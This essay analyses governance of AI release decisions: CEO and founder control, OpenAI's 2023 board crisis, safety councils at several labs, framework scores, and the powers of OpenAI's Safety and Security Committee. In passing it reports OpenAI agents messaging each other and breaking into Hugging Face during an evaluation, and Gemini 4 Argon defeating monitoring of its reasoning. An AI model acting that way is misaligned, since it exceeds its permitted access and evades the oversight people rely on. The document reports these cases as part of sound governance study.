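The release pause covers only some newer models and lasts until Anthropic has better software for detecting misuse, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. Anthropic had released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

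News coverage attributes both measures to Amodei or to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the announcement as Anthropic's first major public decision about releasing a model since its shares began trading. But Anthropic had made the training decision before then. Tech Trenches found that decision in the prospectus of 26 October, where the company told investors it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month".

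US law requires a majority of directors to sign this kind of filing, so most of Anthropic's board presumably knew about the delay by late October. They may have approved it, or first read about it in a draft of the prospectus.

Tech Trenches noted that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. It still believed that the company had moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Verification will matter more in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough. Outside checks are possible. Anthropic had already let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was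 improving about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

### Founders with voting control

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chief executive and board chair. He also controls a majority of the shareholder votes, through special shares that carry ten votes each. The directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. If the board objected to an AI model, its members could argue with him, resign or vote against him, but he could get that vote reversed by replacing directors. He would have much the same control if someone else chaired the board.

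Elon Musk's xAI merged with SpaceX, his rocket company, in 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and has long held most of its votes. Its board also has to spend time on rockets and satellites, which leaves less for a director's concerns about an AI model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is in a weaker position than Musk. Anthropic's founders together hold a narrow majority of the general votes, but trustees can choose most of the directors.

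One possible safety advantage of founder control is that nobody can fire the founder for giving up revenue. A hired chief executive who withholds a profitable model may worry about his job, but Zuckerberg doesn't have to. However, his job is equally secure if he releases a model he shouldn't have.

### The case for the chief executive

The arguments for leaving the decision with the chief executive are that he knows the most, he can act quickly, everyone knows whom to blame, and he has the power to carry out his decision.

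A chief executive sees more of the trade-off between safety and commercial goals than anyone else, because the chief executive can ask the safety team about test results, the sales staff about what customers want, and the finance staff about how long the company can afford to wait. Part-time directors usually know less about each subject.

But the chief executive still depends on what his staff notice and understand. Not For Private Gain recounted that in May 2026 a team at OpenAI saw AI agents on separate tasks sending each other messages, but did not realise how significant this was. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own models were responsible. The chief executive had the authority to stop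 the evaluation, but this was of little use while nobody understood what was happening.

The chief executive controls how much the board learns. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that a review had found that Altman's dismissal was not based on safety concerns. That finding doesn't settle whether the directors had been well informed. A chief executive's greater knowledge is a poor reason to give him the final say if he knows more than the board partly because he tells it little.

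Speed matters most when a model is already doing something dangerous, but even the chief executive may then be slower than the engineer on duty. The case is harder when a serious fault turns up the day before a planned launch, because a chief executive could decide in an afternoon while a board might take several days to convene. But delaying a launch by a few days rarely does much harm. Speed is therefore a good reason to let the chief executive stop a model alone, but a much weaker reason to let him release one alone.

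The third argument is that a chief executive who must sign the decision cannot escape responsibility for it, whereas committee members can blame each other when something goes wrong. This works only if outsiders know who signed, and OpenAI's rules allow a delegate to sign. It also requires somebody who can punish a bad decision, but no one inside Meta can dismiss Zuckerberg. The biggest difficulty is the size of the harm. The threat of dismissal might deter a chief executive from releasing an embarrassing product, but dismissal is a tiny penalty compared with thousands of deaths, and it would come only after people had died.

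A stronger argument for letting the chief executive decide is that he has the power to carry out the decision. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved staff to safety and security, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra computing power. A part-time committee can hold back a model, but it can't easily reassign a hundred engineers or manage a computing budget. If the chief executive disagrees with a safety decision, his staff may also carry it out slowly and badly.

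This shows that a safety body needs the chief executive's cooperation, but not that he should make the final decision. Similarly, an airline needs a qualified mechanic to sign for major repairs before it can put a plane back into service, but that isn't a reason for the mechanic to run the airline.

Because the chief executive controls the whole company, he is also often judging his own plan. He approved the spending on the model, told investors what to expect and perhaps announced a launch date. Delaying the model means admitting that the plan was wrong, or at least too optimistic. Someone who had no part in the plan can find fault with it more easily.

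Financial incentives have the same effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a launch would earn a company $500 million, and that an accident would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. A chief executive who counts only the company's money will launch if the chance of an accident is below 25 per cent, since 25 per cent of $2 billion is $500 million. Counting everyone's losses would lower the limit to 2.5 per cent, so even an honest and well-informed chief executive could accept ten times too much risk.

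It matters what the decision-maker has to consider, because a board that considered only the company's money would make the same mistake as a chief executive who did. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors of its business, including Altman, may consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The rule is an improvement on paper, but an outsider can hardly tell whether money influenced a particular decision.

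Caution doesn't always cost a chief executive money. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, WPXI reported. But Tech Trenches noted that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy it, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the delay.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a company can decide against a launch when its chief executive has the final say. Such cases support only limited conclusions, because companies announce delays but seldom disclose when they have released a model despite doubts about it.

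In November 2026 Toner argued that relying on one trusted person is risky even if the current chief executive deserves the trust. He may leave, and his authority would pass to someone the board chose for other qualities. His judgement may also get worse as the sums involved grow, and if the company has no other check, there may be nobody who can notice and act.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board tried to replace its chief executive in November 2023. The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as quoted by Stokel-Walker. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. The board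 belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the business, so investors could not vote to reverse the decision.

The investors and staff had other ways to apply pressure. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had a financial motive, because a planned sale of staff shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion was now in doubt. By the end of 21 November the directors had agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board.

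The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the earlier directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. They had acted without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The summary deserves some caution because OpenAI didn't publish the full report, and the board that commissioned it had come in through the deal that brought Altman back.

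It is unclear whether the board failed because no board could have overruled Altman or because this one handled it badly. The directors gave little public explanation and couldn't point to a particular danger. If they had presented documented evidence that a model was unsafe, and had a respected successor ready, more of the staff might have stayed. But with so much money at stake, the staff might have revolted anyway. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that an AI company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had been on the losing side, but they had also seen that pressure firsthand.

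Dismissing a chief executive is a much more drastic step than overruling him about one model. Employees who would threaten to resign over Altman's dismissal might complain about a six-week release delay but keep working. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release without removing anybody, so a future disagreement over safety need not become a fight over who runs the company.

### Combining or separating chair and chief executive

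In November 2023, OpenAI's chair and chief executive were different people, but the chair, Greg Brockman, was also the company's president and worked under the chief executive, Sam Altman. Separating the two posts does little to make a board independent if the chair also reports to the chief executive as an employee.

Researchers have studied for decades whether companies do better when different people serve as chief executive and board chair. In *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance*, Dalton, Daily and colleagues (1998) pooled the results of 31 studies, which contained 69 samples and 12,915 observations. They found little evidence of any systematic relationship between separating the posts and financial performance.

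An average effect close to zero can hide differences between companies. In *Apprentice, Departure, and Demotion* (2013), Krause and Semadeni found that separating the posts of chair and chief executive tended to help companies that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well. Separation may help a struggling company by giving it someone to question the chief executive, but in a successful company it may mostly cause confusion about who is in charge.

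Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose their own arrangements, often in response to how well they are doing. Yang and Zhao (2014), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, addressed this by studying the 1989 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States, which suddenly changed the competition many companies faced for reasons unrelated to their boards. Companies that combined the posts of chief executive and chair then outperformed the others by 3 to 4 per cent, and the gap was larger where information was expensive to obtain. Yang and Zhao attributed the difference to faster decisions and lower information costs.

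This is decent evidence that a powerful chief executive has advantages in knowledge and speed. But it is about how well companies respond to competition, and an AI company that responds very quickly to a rival's launch may be cutting its safety tests short.

All three studies measure financial performance. Listed companies publish comparable financial figures every year, whereas serious accidents are rare and hard to compare across industries. The costs of an accident also fall partly on people outside the company, and those costs don't appear in its accounts unless it has to pay them. A company that took a reckless risk and avoided an accident would count as a success in this research. To learn about safety, researchers would have to look at accidents, recalls and regulatory penalties before and after companies separated the two posts.

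## Safety councils led by scientists or safety executives

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 have all set up councils in which other managers share the chief executive's job of judging models. Outsiders can find out little about how these councils work, and in some cases can't find out who chairs them.

| Council | Chair | Other members | Reports to | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
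| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, jointly | Not published | Not published | Advises |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Not published | Not published | No power to decide published |
| Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, shared with OpenAI | Not published | Not published | Not published | Approves some releases, as described in 2023 |
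| G42's Frontier AI Governance Board | Not clear | Four executives | Not clear | Oversees; not clear whether it decides |

### Google DeepMind

Ibrahim is Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and King is its vice-president for responsibility. According to the company's web page *Responsibility & Safety*, current in March 2026, their council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles and advises the teams involved. Legg co-founded DeepMind and is its chief AGI scientist. His council works on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain.

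Neither council seems to have the power to release a model. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum "approves model releases", but Google doesn't name its members. The company also has an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, its parent company. That council only makes recommendations.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) allows a model that has reached a danger threshold to go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This approval right also covers high-risk uses inside Google of models that speed up AI research or might evade human control, but not further development of those models. When judging the risk of misuse, Google may consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker protection,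 which can make its own release look more acceptable.

The "governance function" is probably the Launch Review forum, but this is an inference. In Frontier Risk's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new version overall but called its governance section thin. The reviewer wanted to know who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

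Google made a decision of this kind on 30 September 2026, when it limited its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, publicly explained the decision, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, which mentions neither safety council. The restriction was meant to be temporary. The model card, which thezvi later reviewed in *Gemini 4 Argon*, lists Google's consumer app among the places where the model will be available.

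A month earlier, Google had announced it would move King's team out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team's 90 people test models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, among other things. Some feared losing their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). King replied that the team's work, access, computing power and size would stay the same, and Google said combining its safety teams would give them more influence.

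Google's argument has some merit, because the testers no longer work for the organisation whose models they test. But they now work for executives whose job includes maintaining good relations with governments, and who may be reluctant to publish a result that alarms a regulator. It is unclear whether the Responsibility and Safety Council moved too, or whether King still chairs it.

### Microsoft and G42

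Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board because Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models. In 2023 they said the board approved models above a certain capability level before either company released them. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, neither company seems to have explained how the board works.

In the best-known episode in the board's history, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's prior approval. The board approved the tests later. The public learned about the missing approval only about eighteen months after the tests, when a former OpenAI employee spoke to Kevin Roose, who reported the story in *The New York Times* in June 2024, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that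 the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft's safety framework gives authority over risk to designated senior executives. It also quotes G42's description of its Frontier AI Governance Board, whose members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The description doesn't identify a chair, though the chief responsible AI officer would be the obvious choice.

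None of the four members of G42's board appears to run a product, which removes one source of pressure to launch. However, if the head of responsible AI works for the chief responsible AI officer, as the titles suggest, those two may rarely disagree in a meeting. The board and G42's executive leadership committee receive the results of capability tests at least every six months, which is a long interval for a company that releases models more often than that. Stelling and colleagues thought that the board "plausibly" advises and challenges management, and the text doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

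### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work mostly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the results for consistency between companies.

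Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. On governance, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, G42 38, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25 and Google DeepMind 12. Scores varied widely on the criteria most relevant to safety councils.

| Criterion | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Named executives own the risks | Microsoft, 75% | Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%, the other nine 25% or less |
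| Management has a risk committee | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, median 0% |
| Rules set out how to decide whether to go ahead | Six companies, 75% | Ten of the twelve score at least 50%, Cohere and xAI 10% |
| A senior executive is responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Median 0% |

Most developers have written down a procedure for deciding on a launch, but few have named a person or committee responsible for the risk. Stelling and colleagues also write that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, so a framework can score 75 per cent for its decision rules without specifying this.

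Google DeepMind has two safety councils but scored zero for a management risk committee, because the study counted only what companies wrote in their frameworks. OpenAI also scored zero on that criterion, but its Safety Advisory Group earned it 90 per cent for having an advisory committee. A company could therefore gain a lot of points by adding a paragraph about an existing council to its framework, without making any model safer.

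A developer could also write a commitment into its framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising in its framework to share test results. They scored whether a commitment exists, not its quality, so a committee whose members never object could score well. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall and got the top score for its committee. The study discloses SaferAI's role, but that role is still a reason to give the committee score less weight. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it first place.

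The scores are more useful for showing what companies could promise. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Each of those provisions already appears in at least one company's framework, so other companies would find it hard to argue that they are impractical.

### Scientist, risk officer or product executive

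A chief scientist is the person most likely to understand what a test result means. If a model fails to complete a cyberattack, for example, a scientist can ask whether it lacked the ability or the testers gave it poor tools. On paper, Cohere has gone furthest in putting a scientist in charge, since its chief executive delegates authority over risk to its chief scientist.

Legg shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of having a scientist as chair. In September 2026 he warned that capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and called Anthropic's proposal to slow the release of frontier models "worth considering", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. As a co-founder, he is harder to sideline than an ordinary manager. But he has also spent much of his career trying to build AGI, and a scientist may find it difficult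 to stop a project he has wanted to succeed for twenty years, even without a financial motive.

Scientists may also find it easier to criticise a competitor. Legg had just launched the DeepMind Institute, which studies the effects of AGI. In one of its first essays, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning (凤凰网, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, 2026). Two weeks later Google announced Argon, whose reasoning is readable by default. But thezvi noted from Google's safety report that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. Google deserves credit for publishing this, but it would be more informative to know whether Legg's council discussed it before the launch and what it advised.

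A chief risk or safety officer usually knows less about the models than the chief scientist does and has to rely on the research teams to explain them. But preventing accidents is the officer's whole job, so a year without accidents counts as a success, whereas a scientist or head of product is expected to produce something. The officer's rank is a weakness, because the chief executive typically hires the officer, sets their pay and can replace them with someone more agreeable. Unlike a founder, the officer may also have few allies among the staff.

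A product or operations executive can usefully tell a safety council what a delay would cost, which customers it would affect and how quickly engineers could build a safeguard. But an executive who has promised the launch to customers is a poor choice to chair the council. Under Amazon's framework, test results that cross its threshold go to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that develops the model, along with the chief security officer and a lawyer. The vice-president needs to know the results but shouldn't decide whether they matter.

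Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council has two chairs, an operating executive who can move staff and money and a specialist who focuses on risk. This could work well when they agree. When they disagree, the council needs a rule for whose view prevails, and Google hasn't published one. Without such a rule, the more senior executive will probably get her way.

If a council of managers can stop a launch, the risk officer seems the best of these candidates to chair it, with the chief scientist as a member who has to explain the tests. But that depends on whether the officer can annoy the chief executive without being punished for it.

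### Evidence from banks

Many large banks have a chief risk officer, who tries to stop traders and lenders from taking too much risk. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, economists could compare banks where this officer was powerful with banks where the officer wasn't.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the strength of risk management at just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. Their index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the directors' risk committee was. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

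Their index measures the risk officer's standing more than the reporting line. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied the reporting line directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), which also covers American banks. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

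Both findings support having a safety officer report directly to the board, but neither proves that direct reporting caused the better results. A cautious board might demand direct reports from the risk officer and also refuse to buy risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well anyway. Both studies also measure mainly financial results, as does the research on combining the roles of chair and chief executive.

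In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large American banks increased their holdings of new, complex derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. They argued that other managers policed themselves less once a specialist was in charge of risk. The same could happen at an AI company if engineers treat safety as the council's problem. A council can counter this by requiring the team that built a model to argue that it is safe.

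### An independent agency inside a company

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposed protecting safety staff the way American law has protected certain public agencies. His main example is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A president facing an election would like low interest rates, even if they raise inflation later. The Federal Reserve's governors therefore serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause (misconduct or something similar), and the bank funds itself from interest on its securities.

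Caputo applied this to OpenAI. Its board depends on the Safety Advisory Group for information, but the chief executive appoints the group, so he controls the people who are supposed to help the board check on him. Caputo proposed having the board ratify appointments, protecting members from removal, and paying for the group and the testing team from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. Both would report directly to the board. He thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind could do something similar.

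He accepted that this would slow decisions down and take resources from useful products. American courts have also grown hostile to such agencies. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that a president must be free to dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That constitutional objection doesn't apply to a private company, which can protect a safety chair from dismissal.

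A federal agency has legal protections that a safety council lacks. Congress writes the agency's powers into law, the president can't repeal them alone, and a dismissed official can sue. Inside a company, only the board can give a safety council similar protections. If the board usually sides with the chief executive, it will remove them when the chief executive asks.

Even with a sympathetic board, a contract gives a safety chair only limited protection from dismissal. Suppose, for illustration, that her contract promises $6 million if the company dismisses her without cause, and that her objection to a launch is costing the company $50 million a week. A court would normally award her the money but not reinstate her, so dismissing her would cost the company less than one more day of delay.

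The company might also claim that it had cause for a dismissal. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead its ethical AI team, and said she had broken its code of conduct by moving confidential files out of the company. Her colleague Timnit Gebru had left two months earlier in a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. A rule against dismissal without cause would not have settled either case, because somebody would still have had to decide whether the files were the real reason and whether Gebru had resigned. Such a rule offers no protection if the chief executive makes that decision.

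A chief executive can also weaken the chair without removing her. He can reorganise her team, as Google did with King's, or invite her to the launch meeting only after making the important decisions. A separate fund helps pay salaries, but safety testing also needs computing power and early access to unreleased models, which the company can refuse to provide. Caputo's proposal would be stronger if the board guaranteed these directly, for example by reserving a share of the company's computing power for the safety team, and required board consent for any reorganisation of the team.

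Under such rules, a chief executive can overrule a safety council only after asking the directors, who may want to know why. This safeguard is useful, and it works better if the council's chair regularly meets the directors without other managers present, so that they already know her and have heard her side. NASA tried a related idea when it gave its engineers a line of authority separate from its mission managers.

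Secure tenure could also protect a safety chair who is incompetent or who blocks harmless models for years. Fixed terms of perhaps three years would limit the damage while still giving the chair some security. Caputo doubted that internal institutions would be enough and thought outside regulation would still be necessary.

### Google's council of 2019

All these protections depend on a company being able to choose members whom others will accept. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. On 4 April it dissolved the council, which had never met.

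Most of the anger was about Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, when staff were already unhappy about Google's military work. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council within days.

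A technology that affects everyone needs advisers beyond those Google's staff already agree with, so picking less controversial people was not a simple solution. Many of the technology's users would have shared James's politics, and if staff can veto members, the council may end up trusted only by staff. But employees of a company that says it wants ethical advice can reasonably ask why it chose someone whose views they consider harmful to their colleagues.

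Google made this harder by not deciding whether members were there to represent the public or to give expert advice. To represent the public, the council needed a selection process that the public could see, perhaps with a separate committee to find candidates and consult staff before the announcement. If it was meant to give expert advice, each member needed relevant expertise, and a think-tank president with no particular background in AI was a strange choice. A council that reviews dangerous models has a narrower job, so it can choose people who understand biological weapons, computer security or AI testing, and it has much less reason to balance their politics.

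The episode also shows a drawback of protected tenure. Google could close its council in nine days because the members had no secure terms and no powers. If they had held three-year terms and a right to block releases, the company would have had to keep a council that many of its engineers refused to work with. A company that wants to make its safety council hard to dissolve should therefore choose the first members more carefully than Google did. It could also appoint them for one year at first, and offer longer terms once they have shown that they can do the work and that staff will bring them bad news.

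## An independent director as chair with power to stop a release

Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the company from releasing a model. The managers who lead safety councils at other developers work for a chief executive who can usually replace them, but Kolter doesn't work for OpenAI's chief executive. However, he has a full-time job elsewhere and gets much of his information about a model from the people who want to release it.

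### From Bret Taylor to Zico Kolter

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control future AI systems, had resigned earlier that month (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Bret Taylor chaired both the board and the new committee, and Sam Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). The other two directors on the committee were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness.

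Six of the committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI, and five of those six answered directly or indirectly to Altman, the chief executive. The committee knew a lot about the models but was badly placed to disagree with him. It also couldn't overrule him, because it could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI announced that August that Kolter had joined the board and the committee, while Taylor and Altman were still committee members. He became the committee's chair on 16 September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed three other members: D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer on the committee. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the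 committee's powers would grow from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches.

It wasn't clear that the committee could delay a launch by itself. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman. OpenAI also announced that the committee had reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 to customers on 12 September, three days before the directors signed the resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The committee could therefore probably only advise when it reviewed o1, its first model.

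OpenAI also promised in that announcement that the committee would approve a new framework with criteria for launches. But under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive decides on changes to the framework. OpenAI may have meant a different document, or the committee may have approved this one without public notice.

### The conditions set by California and Delaware

The committee got legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Because a nonprofit controlled the business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the change, and both negotiated conditions before agreeing not to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI that means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI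 recapitalization* (2025). The same document calls the committee "a critical decision maker".

The most detailed public version of the conditions is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Paragraphs 8 to 11 cover the committee.

Under paragraph 8, the company's directors and the committee's members must consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to support an argument for almost any launch. A director could argue that a model will speed up medical research, or that its revenue will pay for a safer successor. But the rule excludes the bare argument that a delay would cost shareholders money, so a director who wants to launch has to explain how humanity gains. Colleagues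 can then ask whether a month's delay would lose much of that gain.

Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It also requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. "Effective" may mean that the contract uses some other mechanism that works like an approval right in practice. The right must be consistent with how things worked before the restructuring, which OpenAI has never fully described.

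Paragraph 10 requires the chair to sit on the Foundation's board and bars the chair from the company's board. Kolter, the chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. Because he only observes, he never has to vote on a company budget that depends on an upcoming launch, and he has no vote on the chief executive's pay.

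Kolter's right to information depends on what the company's directors receive. If managers keep a bad test result from those directors, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle him to see it. He could still demand it through the committee's general oversight powers, but he would have to know to ask for it.

Under paragraph 11, the committee may require safeguards, "up to and including" halting a release, even if the model is below the company's risk thresholds. The Preparedness Framework covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, but Kolter takes a wider view of his job. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he included the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. The committee could therefore halt a model that is useless for building weapons but harms its users' mental health.

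The memorandum is less clear about the committee's power over training and internal use. The committee oversees "model development and deployment" and may be able to require safeguards while a model is still in training, but the memorandum expressly allows it to halt only a release. By the time of a release, the company may have been using the model internally for months.

Paragraph 10 restricts who can chair the committee, but the memorandum sets no conditions for the other members. It names Kolter as chair only for the moment when the restructuring took effect. The Foundation's board could presumably replace him with any other director who isn't on the company's board. OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but appointing a new chair with the same powers might not count as such a change. Delaware gets notice of significant changes in corporate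 governance, which might include a new chair.

Even so, the committee is much harder to get rid of than an internal council. The memorandum can end only with the written consent of both OpenAI and the attorney general, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The contract between the Foundation and the company is weaker protection, because the Foundation would normally have to enforce it against the company, and in early September 2026 nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board.

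### Who has the final say

Published accounts seem to disagree about who decides whether OpenAI releases a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch reporting, the committee makes the final decision on releasing new models.

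Both accounts can be right, because they concern different steps. The chief executive or a delegate makes management's decision, and the committee can then block a release but can't order one.

| Chief executive's decision | Committee's response | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Agrees | Goes on release |
| Release | Halts it or requires more safeguards | Waits |
| Release | No answer, or a tied vote | Waits under an approval right, goes on release under a stop right |
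| Do not release | Any | Stays unreleased unless a board orders otherwise |

The committee thus has the last word on a proposed release only when it blocks the release. The third row of the table is difficult because the memorandum mentions both an "effective approval right" and a power to halt. OpenAI has not published the contract, which presumably settles what happens when the committee says nothing.

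The committee's decisions are also final only with respect to management. The nonprofit's directors created the committee's powers by resolution, so they could presumably narrow them by another resolution after notifying California. Altman is one of those directors, but has only one vote.

Three documents would clear up most of this: the resolution of 15 September 2024, the contract containing the approval right, and an agreement about the staff and services the company must provide to the Foundation. California's memorandum quotes one phrase from the resolution, and the attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public has neither the full resolution nor the contract. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not confirmed that the contractual right was in place.

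OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as "safety and security" either. A new model that can find software flaws obviously qualifies, but it is less clear whether the committee must approve an update that makes ChatGPT more flattering, or a contract to supply models to the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain asked about the Pentagon contract, and also whether the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

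A company may have good reason to keep parts of such a contract secret, such as a description of how OpenAI protects its model weights. There is no obvious security reason to hide the definition of a release or the number of days the committee has to respond.

### How the committee has used its power

O'Brien asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He said the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He described those powers rather mildly, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

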